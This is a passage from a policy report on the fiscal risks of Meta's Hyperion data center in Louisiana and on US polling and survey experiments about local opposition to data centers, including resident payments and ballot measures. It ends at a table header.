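The studies of earlier data centers cover buildings much smaller than Hyperion, so they are little help in estimating the strain of building it. Ginovus expected about 6,500 workers at the peak, three-quarters of them from outside the region. It thought vacant rentals would relieve the pressure on housing, but its figures show about 3,550 vacant rentals across all ten parishes for nearly 4,900 outside workers. The larger plan calls for even more workers. Lake reports rising rents and attempted evictions, and one mother of two in Monroe said there was nowhere to go "if you can't pay triple prices". The service costs above don't include these effects on housing.

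Servers could wear out or become obsolete sooner than expected. In Loudoun County, Virginia, that would shrink the tax base unless companies bought replacements. Richland's tax base would not shrink, because Richland does not tax Meta's equipment, but faster replacement would increase the sales tax forgone. Ginovus depreciated the equipment over 25 years, which is reasonable for a power plant but probably overstates the property tax that would otherwise be due on older servers.

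Automation could reduce the number of technicians and guards a campus needs. That would lower the jobs forecast but hardly affect the revenue forecast, since little of the tax comes from wages. Under the draft terms, Meta would have good reason to keep 500 people even if it needed fewer, but no such reason to keep 1,000.

Cancellation is the largest risk that past data cannot measure. Meta sold about 80 percent of the campus to funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl and leases it back four years at a time, though it will own the chips. Meta can leave if demand for AI falls or another site suits it better. Biz New Orleans' *Report scrutinizes financing of Louisiana data centers* describes a study by the Alliance for Affordable Energy, a consumer group, which found that Meta could leave as early as 2033 and electricity customers would have to pay for the power plants. Entergy's chief executive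 for Louisiana says Meta will cover the full cost during a 20-year service agreement. Both could be right if Meta can end its lease but still owes money under its electricity contract. Outsiders cannot check because the utility contracts are confidential.

If Meta left in 2033, it would be about five years after the first buildings are due to open. By then Meta would have avoided sales tax on at least one set of chips, while the parish would have collected only a few years of property tax on the finished campus. A forecaster can account for this risk by weighting each outcome by its probability. In the hypothetical deal, the project adds $160 million if the company stays for 20 years, or $64 million if it leaves after eight. With a one-in-four chance of the company leaving early, the expected gain falls to $136 million.

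### Which disclosures would narrow the range

The most valuable document would be Meta's comparison of sites, including what other states offered and what each location would have cost. For the $50 billion campus, raising the but-for rate from 30 to 90 percent improves the subsidy's result by $378 million a year, more than any other change in the table. Companies will resist publishing this comparison while they are negotiating elsewhere, but a state could require its release a few years after signing.

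The next most valuable figure to know is how much Meta spends on tax-free equipment for the campus each year. If the actual tax forgone were $250 million a year instead of $500 million, the loss at a 30 percent but-for rate would fall from $311 million to $136 million. Louisiana could publish this spending total annually without revealing which chips Meta bought.

The signed property tax contract would show whether the job target rose with the investment, and the electricity contract would show who pays if Meta leaves early. Annual counts of workers by home parish and previous employer would replace the guesses about commuting and displacement. Those counts would show Richland's residents how many of the 1,000 jobs went to them, though they would do little to show whether the subsidy pays for itself.

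## What residents say they expect and fear

Most Americans oppose having a data center near them, although many of these opponents expect it to create jobs. A favorable forecast can therefore fail to persuade residents, either because they don't believe it or because they think the gains are too small to make up for what they would lose.

### How far opposition has grown

In a November 2025 Harvard and MIT poll, about 40 percent of people supported a data center in their area and 32 percent opposed one, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). Four months later, 71 percent were opposed in Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Much of the apparent increase in opposition probably comes from differences between the polls.

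Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) found that local opposition among registered voters rose from 26 percent in March 2025 to 52 percent in December and 65 percent in April 2026. The December figure was 20 points higher than the Harvard poll's a month earlier. Harvard's respondents may have given milder answers about data centers because they were also judging a petrochemical plant, which 52 percent opposed.

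The answer choices a poll offers also affect how much opposition it finds. Gallup's poll offered four, from strongly favor to strongly oppose (Jones, 2026). *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports a survey that also let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data center. That survey found 49 percent opposed in February and March, around the time Gallup found 71 percent opposed.

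The figures still vary in two later polls. In August, the polling company Public First found 46 percent opposed, according to ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026). Public First conducted the poll in partnership with ITIF, a technology policy think tank that supports building data centers. The newest poll, from mid-November, found 57 percent opposed, according to Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*.

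| Poll | Date | Oppose | Support | Opponents as a share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, in Axios | November 2025 | 32% | 40% | 44% |
| Change Research | December 2025 | 52% | 36% | 59% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| Gallup | March 2026 | 71% | 27% | 72% |
| Change Research | April 2026 | 65% | 25–26% | 72% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | 61% | 14% | 81% |
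| Public First, in ITIF | August 2026 | 46% | 26% | 64% |
| Rasmussen Reports | November 2026 | 57% | 35% | 62% |

The last column leaves out people who were neutral or unsure, which shrinks the gap between Gallup and Annenberg in March from 22 points to 2. The column still doesn't show a trend, because Public First asked about data centers along with nine other kinds of development and Rasmussen polled only likely voters. Every pollster that repeated a question found that opposition had risen, whereas comparing Gallup's 71 percent in March with Rasmussen's later 57 percent would suggest that it had fallen.

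Annenberg's 12-point rise took four months. Rasmussen's figure was 52 percent in July, and its 5-point rise is only slightly more than chance could produce in polls of about 1,000 people. In June, *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (Draeger, 2026) reported 60 percent opposition in the Economist/YouGov poll. Opposition in that poll was close to two-thirds by the end of August, according to YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026).

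Support also falls as the proposed site gets closer to home. In Change Research's April poll, about 36 percent of voters supported building data centers nationally, about 25 percent locally, and 17 or 18 percent on property near their own home. A developer who cites the national figure at a zoning hearing may be overstating local support by nearly half.

### Whether people expect the jobs

Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of people in the Harvard poll said a data center would create long-term jobs, and nearly as many expected economic growth. Fewer than 10 percent thought it would hurt either. Two months later, a Pew Research Center survey of 8,512 adults found much less enthusiasm. In that survey, 25 percent said data centers were mostly good for local jobs and 15 percent said they were mostly bad,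 according to *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026).

It is unlikely that so many people stopped believing in the jobs over the winter. Part of the gap comes from how Pew Research Center (2026) asked about jobs. According to its published questions, Pew asked only people who had heard of data centers, and it let them answer "neither good nor bad" or "not sure".

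| Effect on local jobs, January 2026 | All adults | People who had heard of data centers | People who answered good or bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly good | 25% | 34% | 63% |
| Mostly bad | 15% | 20% | 37% |
| Neither | 17% | 23% | – |
| Not sure | 17% | 23% | – |
| Had not heard of data centers | 25% | – | – |

Among Pew respondents who gave a definite answer, 63 percent said "good," close to Harvard's two-thirds. The match is partly a coincidence, because far more people gave a negative answer to Pew than to Harvard.

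The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in what the polls asked. Harvard asked how a large facility would affect long-term jobs, while Pew asked for an overall judgment. Someone who expects 50 permanent jobs in a county with 50,000 workers could tell Harvard that a data center creates jobs and tell Pew that its effect is neither good nor bad. Someone who thinks the jobs will go to outsiders, or that AI will eliminate other local jobs, could call the effect bad.

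People are less sure about taxes. In Pew's January survey, 23 percent said data centers were mostly good for local tax revenue and 12 percent said mostly bad, but 27 percent were not sure, the highest "not sure" share for any of the five effects in the survey. Local officials tend to value the property tax most, so their main argument is about the effect residents are least sure about.

Both beliefs have since weakened. Pew repeated the questions in July and August, and *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that the share calling data centers bad for local jobs rose from 15 to 24 percent. The share calling them bad for tax revenue rose from 12 to 21 percent, and the share calling them bad for nearby residents' quality of life rose from 30 to 49 percent. Positive and negative views on jobs and tax revenue are now roughly balanced, as *Americans'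 views on data centers have turned more negative* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that between 21 and 24 percent called data centers good for each.

Some of this change could simply reflect greater awareness. The share of adults who had never heard of data centers fell from 25 to 12 percent, and the share who had heard a lot rose from 25 to 35 percent. In January, people who had heard a lot were more negative. But awareness explains very little of the change:

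| Among people who had heard of data centers | January | Summer, if only awareness had changed | Summer, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly bad for local jobs | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| Mostly bad for quality of life nearby | 40% | 41% | 56% |

The middle column applies the January views of people who had heard a lot or a little about data centers to the larger group who had heard of them by summer. The last column assumes that Pew again asked these questions only of people who had heard of data centers. In Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026), Seb Wride of Public First drew a similar conclusion from his own polling, saying that people had changed their minds about the local effects as well as become more familiar with data centers.

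### How much the jobs and taxes count

Jobs are the main reason people give for supporting a data center. When Gallup asked supporters in April to explain their view in their own words, 55 percent mentioned jobs and 13 percent mentioned tax revenue. But only 27 percent of adults supported a local data center in March. If the March and April supporters were similar, about 15 percent of all adults support a local data center and cite jobs as a reason.

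Opponents gave more varied reasons. Half mentioned the use of resources, including 18 percent who mentioned water and 18 percent who mentioned energy. About a fifth mentioned quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic harm such as higher utility bills or the use of taxpayers' money.

Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) asked people in May what they would think about if a company proposed a data center nearby, and let them choose several answers.

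| What people would think about | Share |
|---|---|
| Higher energy or water prices | 58.8% |
| Pollution and other environmental harm | 50.4% |
| People losing work to AI or automation | 43.7% |
| Harm to society from AI | 36.5% |
| New local jobs | 27.1% |
| Extra local tax revenue | 26.7% |

More people would think about the jobs AI might eliminate than about the jobs at the data center, so a promise of 200 permanent jobs may remind them of the much larger number they fear losing to AI.

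A poll for the climate coalition America Is All In (2026) seems to give jobs more weight. Good-paying local jobs were the most convincing reason to support a data center, and 39 percent of respondents ranked them among their top three benefits. But respondents ranked benefits only against each other. The result suggests that developers are right to mention jobs first, but it doesn't show that jobs outweigh people's concerns.

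Opponents are also more willing to act. In Verasight's poll, 27.9 percent would consider contacting an official to oppose a data center, while 9.5 percent would consider doing so to support one. Many of them would never make contact, but a council will probably hear mostly from opponents.

### Why quality of life came out on top

Stephen Ansolabehere, the Harvard political scientist who designed the November 2025 poll, found that people who expected a data center to lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who expected it to raise them. Only 8 percent of the 1,000 people polled expected lower prices, so this estimate depends on about 80 answers.

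The link between prices and support fell by about half when Ansolabehere also accounted for the other beliefs. In simplified form, an analysis like this estimates:

**support = a + b₁(prices) + b₂(pollution) + b₃(jobs) + b₄(growth) + b₅(quality of life)**

Each coefficient (b) measures how much support differs between people who disagree about one effect but agree about the other four. The Salata Institute reports that quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor, while jobs, growth, pollution and electricity prices mattered about equally. Axios, which covered the same poll earlier, also ranked quality of life first but reported that it mattered twice as much as electricity prices.

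Jobs may still have a substantial effect on support, because "quality of life" can include jobs, along with noise, traffic and pollution, as the Salata Institute notes. Suppose that expecting jobs directly raises a person's chance of supporting a data center by 5 percentage points. It also raises their chance of expecting a better quality of life by 20 points, and that expectation raises their chance of support by 50 points. The full effect of expecting jobs is then 5 + (0.2 × 50), or 15 points. The analysis would show only the direct 5 points, because it compares people with the same expectations about quality of life.

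Causation could also run the other way. Someone who dislikes technology companies may oppose the data center first and then say it would spoil the area. Correlations from one survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would need to run an experiment that randomly varies what they tell people about a project.

Ansolabehere's result is still good evidence that electricity prices are not the only reason people oppose data centers. Gallup found a similar pattern. Among people who worried about the environment, 78 percent were opposed, compared with 52 percent of those who didn't. The gap was smaller for worry about the cost and supply of energy, with 73 percent of those who worried opposed and 65 percent of the rest.

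### Virginia, where the revenue has arrived

Virginia is the best place to see whether people accept data centers more once the benefits have arrived. When a Washington Post-Schar School poll asked Virginia voters whether they would be comfortable with a new data center in their community, 69 percent said yes in 2023 and 35 percent did in March 2026 (Halper, Clement and colleagues, *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers*).

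Voters' support for tax breaks also fell, from 61 to 37 percent, even though the question specified data centers that create at least 1,000 jobs. A typical Virginia building has about 50 workers, so most projects would create far fewer jobs than that. Asked separately about the state's sales tax exemption, 26 percent wanted to keep it and 67 percent wanted to end it.

In the same poll, 56 percent of voters still said data centers had a positive effect on job growth, but only 35 percent would be comfortable with a new one. At least 21 percent of voters therefore believed in the jobs but were not comfortable with a new data center. Similarly, nearly two-thirds of respondents in the Harvard poll expected jobs and about 40 percent were supportive, so at least a fifth expected jobs but did not support the project.

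Virginians were more skeptical about taxes. Fewer than half said data centers helped fund county governments or lower property tax rates. In Loudoun County, where data centers provide more than a third of general fund revenue, 51 percent saw a benefit to local government funding. But only 25 percent saw one for property tax rates, and 51 percent thought data centers were making their tax bills worse. The poll included 160 Loudoun voters, so these figures could easily be off by 8 points.

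Terry Clower, a public policy professor at George Mason University, told The Washington Post that anyone in Loudoun who sees no benefit from data centers "should look at their tax bill". The county has cut its tax rate by 30 percent over the past decade, but home values have risen, so a homeowner's bill may still have gone up. The bill also doesn't show how much higher it would be without data centers.

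### Distrust of the people making the promises

Third Way, a center-left think tank that wants more data centers, held an online focus group with 100 swing voters in June 2026. *What's in It for Me?* (Sagatelova and Becker, 2026) found that participants doubted the promised jobs and revenue would reach their communities. One said that large companies take tax breaks and "then do not follow through with the jobs". Another expected many jobs at the beginning but only a handful to maintain the finished data center.

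The second participant describes data centers accurately. The first participant's complaint fits many earlier subsidy deals better, but residents can rarely check how many people a data center employs.

Participants also watched the investor Kevin O'Leary tell Tucker Carlson that an AI campus in Utah would create 2,000 long-term jobs. Carlson asked whether those jobs justified what AI would do to other workers. Participants, including many liberals, overwhelmingly agreed with him. They heard a forceful rebuttal along with the promise, so their reaction doesn't show how people respond to the promise alone.

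Sagatelova and Becker conclude that most participants would be open to new data centers if they believed their communities would get the benefits. They caution that the results only suggest a general direction and don't represent the whole population. People may find it easier to say they would accept a project under ideal conditions than to accept a real one.

Some people in the industry blame opposition on a lack of information instead. Wannie Park, who runs an energy management company for data centers, attributed it to "a lack of education" in *Americans would rather live near a nuclear power plant* (Gioino, 2026). *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (CBS News, 2026) partly supports this view, reporting that unfamiliarity adds to people's unease. But CBS also found that people tended not to favor a local data center however much they felt they knew. In Pew's January survey,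 26 percent of people who had heard a lot about data centers called them bad for local jobs, compared with 16 percent of those who had heard a little. More publicity alone therefore seems unlikely to reduce opposition, although people who have heard a lot are not necessarily well informed.

### False, too small or beside the point

Disbelief in the promised benefits explains only part of the opposition. More people disbelieve the promises of tax revenue than the promises of jobs, and disbelief has grown during 2026. The overlap in the Virginia and Harvard polls shows that many other people accept that a data center brings jobs but still don't want one.

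When Public First asked about nearby land with no other viable use, 49 percent said they would rather leave it empty than have a data center there, and 33 percent preferred the data center. Those who preferred empty land presumably expect noise, higher bills or other harm to outweigh whatever the project pays. Only 23 percent opposed a new warehouse, and 44 percent supported one, so the objection is not to large buildings in general.

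Wride attributes the difference partly to growing concern about AI. When Public First asked about building more data centers in America, support exceeded opposition by 18 points if the purpose was banking, video and photo storage, but opposition led by 2 points if it was training AI models. But Change Research found that mentioning AI barely changed local opposition, perhaps because most people already associated data centers with AI.

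Annenberg's surveys also complicate Wride's explanation. In spring, 42 percent of Americans expected AI to harm the country, and in summer 39 percent did, which is statistically unchanged. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points over the same period. Heavy users of AI were about as opposed as people who never used it, at 60 and 64 percent. Growing fear of AI therefore can't explain the rise, but people may have started to connect an existing fear with the data centers proposed nearby. Promising more jobs or a stronger clawback would do little to ease that fear, though either might persuade someone who mainly doubts that the company will keep its word.

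## Whether better offers change minds

Surveys suggest that a developer facing opposition can win some people over by promising more jobs, hiring more local people, paying residents directly or accepting tougher rules. The number of jobs seems to matter less than who gets them. Many opponents say they would refuse any sum of money. Almost all the evidence is about hypothetical projects, so it is more useful for comparing offers than for predicting how a town will react to a real one.

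### What random assignment adds

In January 2026, a POLITICO poll found that 53 percent of people living within a mile of a data center would support a new one nearby, compared with 31 percent of those living 20 miles or more away. Familiarity might make people more supportive, but Plautz and Marshall (2026) suggest in *What do people know about data centers?* that people near data centers may also be more likely to live in urban areas. An ordinary poll can't separate the two explanations.

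Survey experiments avoid this problem by letting chance decide who sees what. Suppose researchers show half of their respondents a project with 50 permanent jobs and the other half the same project with 200. Before reading anything, the two groups were alike on average, so any difference in support beyond chance comes from the jobs:

**effect of the better offer = average support in the group that saw it − average support in the other group**

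In the same POLITICO poll, 49 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 supported building more data centers in the United States, but only 28 percent supported a push by President Trump to develop AI models by building them. The second question added both Trump and AI, so either could explain the drop. Randomly assigning respondents to four versions of the question (mentioning Trump, AI, both or neither) would show how much each contributed.

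A conjoint experiment extends this idea to many features. Respondents read descriptions of imaginary projects whose features are all chosen at random, and either choose between two projects or rate them one at a time. To measure the effect of local hiring, researchers take the average rating of projects that hire only locals and subtract the average for those that don't. Both groups have about the same mix of wages, job numbers and companies, so these features don't skew the comparison.

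The University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes another experiment, which tests what kinds of local investment the public wants from developers. Researchers randomly assigned people to one of four conditions and measured their opinions before and after. Comparing each person's two answers makes small effects easier to detect, but people who have just stated their opposition may be reluctant to reverse it minutes later. The overview does not report which investment raised support most. An experiment on tax breaks for foreign companies provides more detailed evidence on what makes an offer attractive.

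### Who gets the jobs

*Beyond Pandering* (Jud, 2023) surveyed 1,999 American adults in January 2022. Respondents each read about five imaginary foreign investments, described by ten features with three possible versions each. After each one, they rated their support for a decision by their local council to cut the investor's property taxes, using a five-point scale.

| Feature | More popular version | Less popular version | Difference |
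|---|---|---|---|
| Company's reputation | Highly innovative: 3.21 | Involved in corruption: 2.82 | 0.39 |
| Local hiring | Hires only locals: 3.17 | Hires locals only for low-paid jobs: 2.80 | 0.37 |
| Local small business association | Supports the project: 3.10 | Opposes it: 2.95 | 0.15 |
| New jobs | 500: 3.09 | 40: 2.95 | 0.14 |
| Wages | 30% above those of domestic companies: 3.01 | The same: 2.97 | 0.04 |

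Projects with 40 jobs and projects with 200 both scored 2.95. A data center developer that raises its promise from 50 permanent jobs to 200 should therefore expect little extra support for its tax break. Promising to hire only locals had more than twice the effect of raising the number of jobs from 40 to 500, but few developers make that promise binding.

Respondents also slightly preferred smaller investments. Jud suggests that residents can't tell much from the dollar value about whether they will benefit, because much of the money may go into machinery. This is especially true of data centers, where most of the investment is in equipment, so announcing a $10 billion project may impress officials more than voters.

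These effects are modest. The gain from local hiring is about 0.3 standard deviations, which would move some undecided people but few committed opponents. Jud also asked people about the tax break rather than the project, and someone could welcome a factory but object to subsidizing it.

*How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* (Heering and Voeten, 2025) tested data centers directly in a German experiment. Respondents strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones. The operator's origin had a large effect even compared with the energy source or a substantial increase in electricity prices. Reminding people about digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own data and computing, only slightly raised support for building more data centers. An American company in Germany may therefore gain less from improving its terms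 than from finding a European operator. In both experiments, people cared at least as much about who was behind a project as about its economic terms.

### Data centers against warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills

The University of Virginia's other experiment compared data centers with three facilities that people also tend to resist. Cole (2026), in *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers*, reports that the researchers randomly assigned each of 809 American adults to consider one facility within 10 miles of home, either a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill.

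People liked warehouses most and landfills least, and they opposed data centers more than nuclear plants. They also rated how much the facility would benefit themselves, their neighborhood, their town, their state and the country. Data centers ranked last for local benefits but nearly matched nuclear plants for national ones. They were the only type of facility whose expected benefits grew with distance from home.

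The researchers also asked people to write down their thoughts. A third of those considering a warehouse mentioned jobs, always favorably, compared with 15 percent of those considering a data center. With about 200 people per facility, that gap is too large to be chance. A fifth of the comments about data center jobs were skeptical, but that share is very uncertain because it represents only about six of around 30 comments.

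People considering data centers also thought the builders were the most likely to break promises, alter facts and hurt the community to get ahead. Warehouse builders were rated best, although many people associate warehouses with Amazon, another large technology company. *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers* (Kutner, 2026) quotes Maura Austin, one of the researchers: "We think people are channeling that resistance into data centers." If the researchers are right, people are judging the AI industry as well as the building.

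The AI explanation is plausible, but data centers also differ from warehouses in how much power and water they use and how many people they employ. The experiment's random assignment shows that people react differently to the two facilities, but it can't show which difference is responsible. Some of the reaction is clearly about the building rather than AI. Some warehouses employ far more people per square foot than data centers, so people who expect more jobs from one are right. To test the AI explanation, researchers could describe the same data center to everyone and randomly vary whether it trains AI models or stores bank records.

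If the main problem is that the benefits go elsewhere, a developer could try to bring some of them back as cash.

### The price of support

Two surveys asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to accept a data center, and both produced a figure of about $10,000. The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked in June, and Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) describes a poll from early to mid-October.

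| | University of Virginia, June | Heatmap, October |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 2,642 people who did not support a local data center, from a survey of over 3,200 adults | 2,500 registered voters |
| Payment | One-time tax rebate for all residents, negotiated with the local government | One-time cash payment |
| In return | Being willing to say they support the project | A data center near them |
| Refusals | 22% would accept only more than $1 million | A majority would accept no amount |
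| Median price | $10,000 among non-supporters | About $10,000 among those who would take the money |

The two medians imply very different levels of public acceptance. About 17 percent of respondents in the Virginia survey already supported a local data center. If half of the rest would accept $10,000, that payment would raise support to about 59 percent. If the median leaves out the 22 percent who wanted more than $1 million, support would reach about 50 percent. In Heatmap's poll, fewer than half of voters would take any money, and only about half of those, or roughly a quarter of all voters, would settle for $10,000.

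Wording probably explains much of the gap. Heatmap explicitly offered the option of refusing any amount, which makes refusal easy and respectable. In the Virginia question, the company is "willing to negotiate" and the government is working on a deal for everyone, so the payment sounds more like public policy than a private bargain. Respondents were also asked what it would take to win their support, which invites them to name a number. Heatmap also polled four months later and included only registered voters.

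People who refused the money didn't necessarily oppose a data center. Heatmap asked supporters too, and some of them may have turned down the payment because they didn't think they needed it.

The estimated price of support also depends on how researchers treat extreme answers. An unsigned working file, *Data Center Public Sentiment*, appears to contain early answers to the Virginia question. One person asked for $10³⁰⁸, which makes the average meaningless, and a strong opponent asked for minus one dollar. The file counts existing supporters as asking for nothing, which gives a median of $5,000 for everyone who answered. Leaving out people who wanted more than $1 billion lowers the median to $2,500, and leaving out those who wanted more than $1 million lowers it to $1,000. Many of these extreme answers are refusals written as numbers, so a developer that dropped them as "unserious" could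 conclude that support costs a fifth of what it does.

Even the serious answers may be too high, since people lose nothing by asking for more in a survey. Plautz and Marshall report that in the POLITICO poll, support halved among people open to a local data center if it added $10 a month to energy bills. At $25 a month, 48 percent were opposed. A payment of $10,000 would cover an extra $25 a month for 33 years. Non-supporters therefore seem to want compensation for much more than higher bills, or they expect bills to rise much further, or they are bargaining. It would be more reliable to offer each person one randomly chosen amount and record whether they accept. The share accepting each amount would show how much a larger payment increases support.

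In the Virginia survey, the payment needed to win over non-supporters also rises with income. The median was $10,000 in households earning under $75,000, $25,000 in those earning between $75,000 and $150,000, and $50,000 in those earning more. A flat payment would therefore win over more people in poorer counties, including some of the remote ones that AI developers now consider, but it would not persuade the wealthier opponents, who can better afford lawyers.

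### Checks for residents

On October 21, shortly before the November 2026 elections, President Trump urged companies to "pay the community, and/or individuals within the community, a 'dividend'". The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a technology think tank, had promoted the idea earlier. Heatmap traces it to Alaska's Permanent Fund, which sends residents checks from the state's oil, gas and mineral royalties. The comparison is loose because Alaskans share income from resources their state owns, while a data center dividend would be a company's payment to people who might otherwise object.

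Democrats' election wins after heavily attacking data centers are weak evidence about payments, though Heatmap argues that they cast doubt on the idea. Trump's post came less than two weeks before the vote, voters were choosing between candidates on many issues, and few if any had received a check. Trump is also a difficult messenger for payments, because Harris voters did not much like data centers when a pollster attached his name to them.

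NorthPoint, which is developing a data center project linked to Amazon, made residents of Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, an actual offer of $10,000 each. According to Heatmap, residents compared the offer to a bribe, which shows that a payment can become a new reason to attack a project. If the Virginia median were a good guide, the offer should have won over about half of the opponents. The reported reaction doesn't show what share would have taken the money, because the people who speak to reporters may be more opposed than their neighbors.

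Heatmap also lists De Soto, Kansas, among the places where developers have tried the idea. The mayor there expects $10 million a year in electricity taxes and fees, or roughly $1,400 per resident, which would pass $10,000 each in a little over seven years. A household might value this money less than a check, because the council decides how to spend it and residents may not notice the services it pays for. But money paid to the city is harder to describe as a bribe than a check to each resident.

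Developers of the largest campuses could afford these sums, but getting people to accept the money is harder. The UVA National Security Institute calculates that paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million, 12 times the community payments that Lancaster, Pennsylvania, negotiated. The same payment to everyone in Richland Parish, Louisiana, would cost about $200 million. That is 0.4 percent of Meta's planned $50 billion investment there, and less than half of the roughly $500 million in tax that Louisiana's governments may forgo on the campus each year.

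### When payment reduces consent

Adding money to an offer can make people less likely to accept it, contrary to what economists usually assume. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) reports the best-known example, a 1993 survey of residents of an area in central Switzerland that the authorities were considering for a nuclear waste repository. About 51 percent were willing to accept the repository. When the researchers asked the same people again and offered each resident a yearly payment, only about 25 percent were willing. The payments ranged from roughly $2,200 to $6,500 a year, and raising the offer persuaded almost nobody who had refused.

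Frey and Oberholzer-Gee call this crowding out. Some residents accepted the repository as a civic duty, since the country had to put its waste somewhere. The payment made accepting it seem like a sale instead, and many of them did not want it on those terms. People can also take an offer of payment as a sign that a project is more dangerous than they thought, because a company wouldn't normally pay neighbors to accept something harmless.

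The Swiss comparison applies only partly to data centers. Payments can only crowd out willingness that already exists, and half of the Swiss residents were willing. In the Virginia survey, fewer than a fifth of Americans supported a local data center, so payments could at most eliminate that small group's support. Americans also have less reason to see accepting a data center as a duty, because it is a private company's project. People who accept that it benefits the country may feel some obligation, but they would have to feel it toward a developer they consider opportunistic.

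Neither American survey can show whether payments crowd out existing support. The Virginia researchers asked only non-supporters to name a price, so they could not detect supporters whom a payment would put off. Suppose 20 of 100 residents support a project, and a payment persuades 30 of the other 80 but offends 10 of the original supporters. Support would rise to 40, but researchers who surveyed only the non-supporters would predict 50.

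Heatmap included supporters in its survey but did not ask a comparison group about the same project without a payment. A majority refused any amount, but Rasmussen found in November that 57 percent opposed a local data center anyway, so ordinary opposition could explain most of the refusals. The "bribe" complaint in Hazle Township fits the Swiss findings better, because residents there objected to the payment itself. A clear test would randomly assign half of a sample to hear about a project and the other half to hear about the same project with a payment, then compare total support.

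### Whether subsidies win politicians credit

Payments to residents are rare, and most offers still go through elected officials, who grant a tax break and announce the jobs. Officials may have a reason to do this even when the subsidy achieves little. The political scientists Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky argue, in Jud's summary, that offering an incentive shows voters that a politician is trying to create growth. If the company goes elsewhere, the politician can still claim to have used every available tool.

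Jud tested how far this works in a second experiment. The same 1,999 people read that their local council was competing for a foreign investment. Jud randomly varied whether the project was attractive, whether the council offered more or less than rival places, and whether the company came. The attractive project was a factory for an innovative German drug company, with many well-paid jobs, all for locals. The unattractive one was a warehouse for a Chinese logistics company, with 40 jobs at ordinary wages. The logistics company had a history of bribing officials, and the local small business association opposed the project. People then rated the council's decision from 0 to 10.

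| | Council offered less than rivals | Council offered more than rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive project | 6.19 | 6.61 |
| Unattractive project | 4.38 | 4.34 |

Choosing the attractive project raised approval by about two points. Offering more than rivals added about 0.4 points for that project and nothing for the unattractive one. People were also more forgiving when a council made a large offer for the attractive project and lost it. So an official can gain a little from a subsidy, but only for a project voters already want. The results were stronger without the 43 percent of respondents who failed at least one attention check.

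Jud expected voters to punish a large subsidy for the unattractive project, but they did not. He suggests that voters may already have thought the project deserved no incentive. The council always offered an incentive, so the experiment can't show whether offering none would have been more popular.

It is unclear which of the two projects a data center resembles. Jud gives a data center in a rural town as an example of a low-quality investment, because few people there have the skills to run it. But the unattractive project had other serious problems, including a record of bribery, and the conjoint results suggest that offering only 40 jobs contributed little to the negative reaction. A data center that trained and hired local people, with the support of local businesses, might earn its council some credit.

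Real subsidies have backfired. In a Marquette University poll, 46 percent of Wisconsin residents opposed the state's deal with Foxconn and 38 percent favored it, even though the company promised 13,000 jobs. In Grand Forks, North Dakota, the city council offered the Chinese company Fufeng a 90 percent discount on local property taxes for a $700 million corn mill with 200 permanent jobs, the same number that Applied Digital promises in Boyce. Residents objected to the wastewater, unfair competition with local farmers and the risk of spying, and the council stopped the project in February 2023. Grand Forks shows that 200 jobs may count for little once residents distrust the company, though few data center developers are suspected of spying.

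### Broken promises and binding rules

Many residents doubt that companies will deliver, so a credible promise might persuade them more than a larger one. Jud varied the company's reputation, which bears on this indirectly. Respondents penalized corruption, and they also rated a tax break 0.28 points lower when the company was close to bankruptcy than when it was highly innovative. Both problems give people a reason to doubt that a project will turn out as promised. But Jud did not test the effect of a company having missed an earlier jobs target, or of adding a clawback to the tax break.

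Researchers could test whether a clawback restores trust by describing the same data center to everyone and randomly adding the company's record on past job promises, a clawback, both or neither. If the clawback raised support mainly among people who had read about broken promises, it would be restoring trust. If it had no effect on anyone, the opposition would have more to do with noise, electricity bills or AI. A clawback could also lower support by drawing attention to the chance that the promised jobs won't appear.

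Polling suggests that a different kind of condition, AI safety rules, can also affect acceptance. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. When a proposed data center came with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent wanted to keep it out and 21 percent would allow it. With safety guardrails, those shares were 38 and 47 percent. AI safety rules would not make a data center quieter or reduce its power use, so a swing that large suggests that people object to more than the building.

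The true effect may be smaller. Asking about a data center without guardrails makes one with guardrails look better, especially if the same people see both versions. The institute also reports that 72 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans would accept a data center with guardrails, far above the overall figure of 47 percent. Those higher figures probably come from a question that made people choose between the two versions and did not let them reject both. A town council can reject the project, but it has little power to regulate how a company trains its AI models.

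## Ballot votes and local restrictions

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers. The majority favored limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), an analysis for the election reference site Ballotpedia. By then, local governments had adopted about 600 restrictions of their own, most of them that year. Because a ban can end a project, these decisions are firmer evidence than poll answers of how little the promised jobs and tax revenue persuade people, though the places that made them are not a random sample.

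### What voters decided

| Kind of measure | Number | Result |
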